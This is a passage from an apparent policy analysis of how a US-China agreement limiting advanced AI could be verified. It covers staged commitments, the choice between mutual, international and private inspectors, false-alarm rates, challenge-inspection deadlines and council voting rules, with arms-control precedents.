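In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments would start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the locations of data centres, but not model weights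 or algorithms. Each side would also announce major training runs in advance.

In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth. In the fifth, countries would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth they would put the solutions into practice.

Governments need not follow this order. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but they have not announced a promise about cyberattacks like the one in the first. The plan also sets no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Trial results could serve as those conditions. For example, the parties could start giving advance notice of training runs at once, and the limit on training could become binding after a successful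 trial in each country.

This would make it easy for a reluctant government to delay by repeatedly demanding one more trial. Negotiators could instead fix a date on which the limit takes effect with the best method tested by then, unless both sides agree to postpone it. If no method works well by that date, the parties would have to start with a looser limit or accept more intrusive inspections.

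The parties would also need a way to handle honest mistakes. Officials could not predict the exact yield of a nuclear test, so the 1974 treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year under what became known as the "whoops" clause. Mistakes under an AI agreement would more often be late or incorrect reports. In the 1991 seismic test, about 13,000 detections came in late over six weeks. If the parties treated every late report as a suspected breach, they would have little time for serious cases. During the first year, a state could correct such errors without penalty, as long as inspectors could still account for the chips.

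### Choosing the inspectors

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. START also provided for permanent monitoring, so Americans stayed at Votkinsk for about two decades in all.

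The advantage of this arrangement is that the inspectors report to the government that needs convincing. Each side also has a reason to treat the other's inspectors fairly, because its own are at the other's factory. But permanent posts are expensive. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest cost and greater trust at the time as reasons why New START did without them.

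Mutual inspection also depends on the wider relationship between the countries involved. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June.

An international agency employs its own inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) do. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW has only about 100 inspectors. A private auditor would work for a fee, like the firms that American AI companies are now hiring under the White House accord.

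| | Rival governments | International agency | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts the result | The government that sent the inspectors | Countries with no inspectors of their own | Mostly the client and its regulator |
| Main danger to secrets | Inspectors work for a rival | Staff may leak, or spy for their home countries | Auditors may also work for competitors |
| Main weakness | Access can end when relations worsen | Pay and procedures may not keep up with AI | The company being checked may choose and pay them |
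| Best suited to | Checks between two powers | Agreements with many members | Routine checks of company records |

The best historical data on this choice come from *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), produced during a research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre organised in April 2026. The paper sorts 99 verification mechanisms from arms control agreements by who carried them out. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among more states, the parties did so in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did in 26%, and an existing outside body did in 21%.

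Institutions carried out only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges to a state's compliance. They tended to have access to wider areas, whereas states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states did.

These figures have serious limits. About 60 people worked on the sprint's projects for just two days. The team's page reports 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues report 33. The data stop in 2015 and describe what the agreements provided for, not whether the inspectors caught anyone. If two of the nine challenge cases belonged in another category, the institutions' share would fall from 69% to 54%. Private auditors are not one of the categories, so the data provide no evidence for or against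 them.

Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral government oversight of laboratories while preparing for a later international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral arrangements insufficient and want a new organisation that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. They acknowledge that it would struggle to recruit. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

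MIRI's draft combines two of the models. An international technical body would run the system, and the United States and China would each keep its own verification effort. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. That would reassure them about compliance but remove the main reason a company might prefer an international inspector to a rival's.

Mutual inspection seems the most realistic choice for a first agreement between the United States and China, because neither is likely to accept a third party's word on a question this important. Auditors could prepare the records, and a small joint office could operate the sealed equipment so that inspectors never handle the secrets. If dozens of countries joined later, they would need an inspection agency, since they could not all inspect one another.

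### From an alarm to an inspection

Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 checks a year, roughly one a week at each of 20 data centres, and one check involves a real breach. Their method detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest cases. On average, it will produce 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01), so only about 8% of alarms (0.9 of 10.9) will be real.

A second check makes a large difference if it fails for different reasons than the first. The table shows the effect of improving the first check and of adding a second one with the same error rates.

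| Checking method | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% false alarms | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| One check, 1% false alarms | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Two independent checks, each with 1% false alarms | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

The second check reduces the share of breaches that inspectors catch from 90% to 81%. The gain from adding it is also much smaller if the same unusual but lawful software can trigger false alarms in both checks.

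A first alarm should therefore lead to a request for an explanation, not an accusation. Under MIRI's draft, the state with a concern notifies the other state, the head of the technical body and the governing council. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for such a reply.

If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a place it suspects. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives the example of a country that appears to be building a secret data centre. Once the council approves the visit, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until they enter, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser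 must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrive. If the accuser waits for an explanation and the host uses all its allotted time, inspectors will arrive at least six days after the complaint, while 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in three days. The draft lets a state request an inspection without waiting, but the council still has to meet and agree.

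The parties could add a temporary freeze, in which the host would stop the suspicious job after a second alarm and preserve its records until inspectors had an answer. Stopping all 10,000 chips for five days would lose 1.2 million chip-hours, worth $2.4 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If every first alarm led to a freeze, ten false alarms a year would waste $24 million. With two independent checks, the average annual cost would be about $240,000.

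Inspectors at the site would count the chips, compare the records with the hashes they already held and rerun samples of the work. They should then report what they found, what they could not see and whether the host had limited their access. Governments will probably want to decide for themselves, as a separate step, whether anything in the report amounts to a breach.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector, which may help explain why the right to request challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty went unused for so long. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. But if one alarm were enough to trigger an inspection, more than nine in ten inspections would find nothing, and hosts would soon complain of harassment. An automatic trigger would work better if each alarm led to a second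 check before any inspection.

### How technical doubt becomes political

People who accept the same error rates can still disagree about how likely an alarm is to be real, because they held different beliefs about the rival beforehand. The instrument cannot settle that disagreement. The 8% figure assumes one breach in 1,000 checks. An official who expects ten breaches a year would put the chance at 48%, and an official who expects one breach in ten years would put it below 1%.

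In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. More inspections would also have given inspectors more chances to spy.

Seismology alone could not determine the right number of inspections. In a hypothetical year with 100 ambiguous tremors, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven would have a 7% chance. If analysts could narrow the suspects to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Science can help narrow the list, but governments still have to decide what chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In 1963 they disagreed about the number of inspections,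 the procedures and the treaty language, and they left underground tests out of the ban.

Opponents of a treaty can exploit genuine doubts. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, for example, does muffle its seismic signal. Daley describes how critics of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made this trick look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out unnoticed. He expects the same arguments over AI, such as how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect. Some objections will expose real flaws, and others will be attempts to block an agreement by demanding perfection.

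Syria's breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows the same problem after an attack. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit and relied on samples, interviews and other evidence. That October they blamed the Syrian government.

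Russia, Syria's ally, attacked the finding partly because nobody had visited the site, and it used its UN Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. The lack of a visit did weaken the evidence, but Russia had vetoed earlier measures against Syria, so better evidence might not have changed its vote.

Wasil and colleagues note that the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges. The vote was 87 to 15 in April 2021, four years after the attack. Russia voted against the suspension but could not block it, because the convention requires only a two-thirds majority for such decisions.

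### A council that must agree unanimously

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide on suspected breaches. The council would need consensus to order a challenge inspection or take any other active step. Either member could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which makes the procedure weakest against the two states that matter most. Every other country would have to accept an inspection that both members wanted.

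The case for unanimity is that neither power would join a council that could outvote it. While the council has only two members, majority voting would also require both to agree. The American-Soviet commission under START worked by consensus too, and it helped resolve disputes about compliance. The commission under New START had the same rule, but it had not met for more than a year when the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023. Consensus can work when both governments want to keep an agreement, but it makes obstruction easy for a government that no longer does.

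Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspected state needs 31 votes to keep inspectors out. The United States and China could adopt a two-member version in which an inspection goes ahead unless both agree to cancel it. To discourage either state from using inspections to gather secrets, they could keep the yearly limit of 20 visits and deduct extra visits from a state's allowance if it makes a baseless request.

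The draft handles deadlock more dangerously, by letting a state take "Protective Actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, attacking with military force. The council reviews each action, but it needs consensus, so a member that had attacked could block a finding against itself.

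MIRI argues that a clear threat of force deters cheating, and that the draft limits attacks to what is necessary and proportionate. The false-alarm calculation is a strong reason for caution, because a government that treated a single alarm as credible evidence would be wrong more than nine times in ten. Blocking an inspection would also leave the accuser with less information while it was considering an attack.

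Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on a graduated response. The first steps could be extra inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. The response could depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the breach. One alarm would require an explanation, while two independent alarms would require a freeze and a visit. If the suspected state refused the visit, chip sales to it could stop automatically, without a council vote. If inspectors confirmed a forbidden run, the host would have to place the weights under joint control, though inspectors could not rule out that it had kept a copy.

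Governments may still ignore what inspectors find. After an opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA confirmed violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal lifted those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program and closer monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, even though the IAEA's reports showed Iran was complying. Critics had argued that the deal was too narrow and that Iran might still be hiding something.
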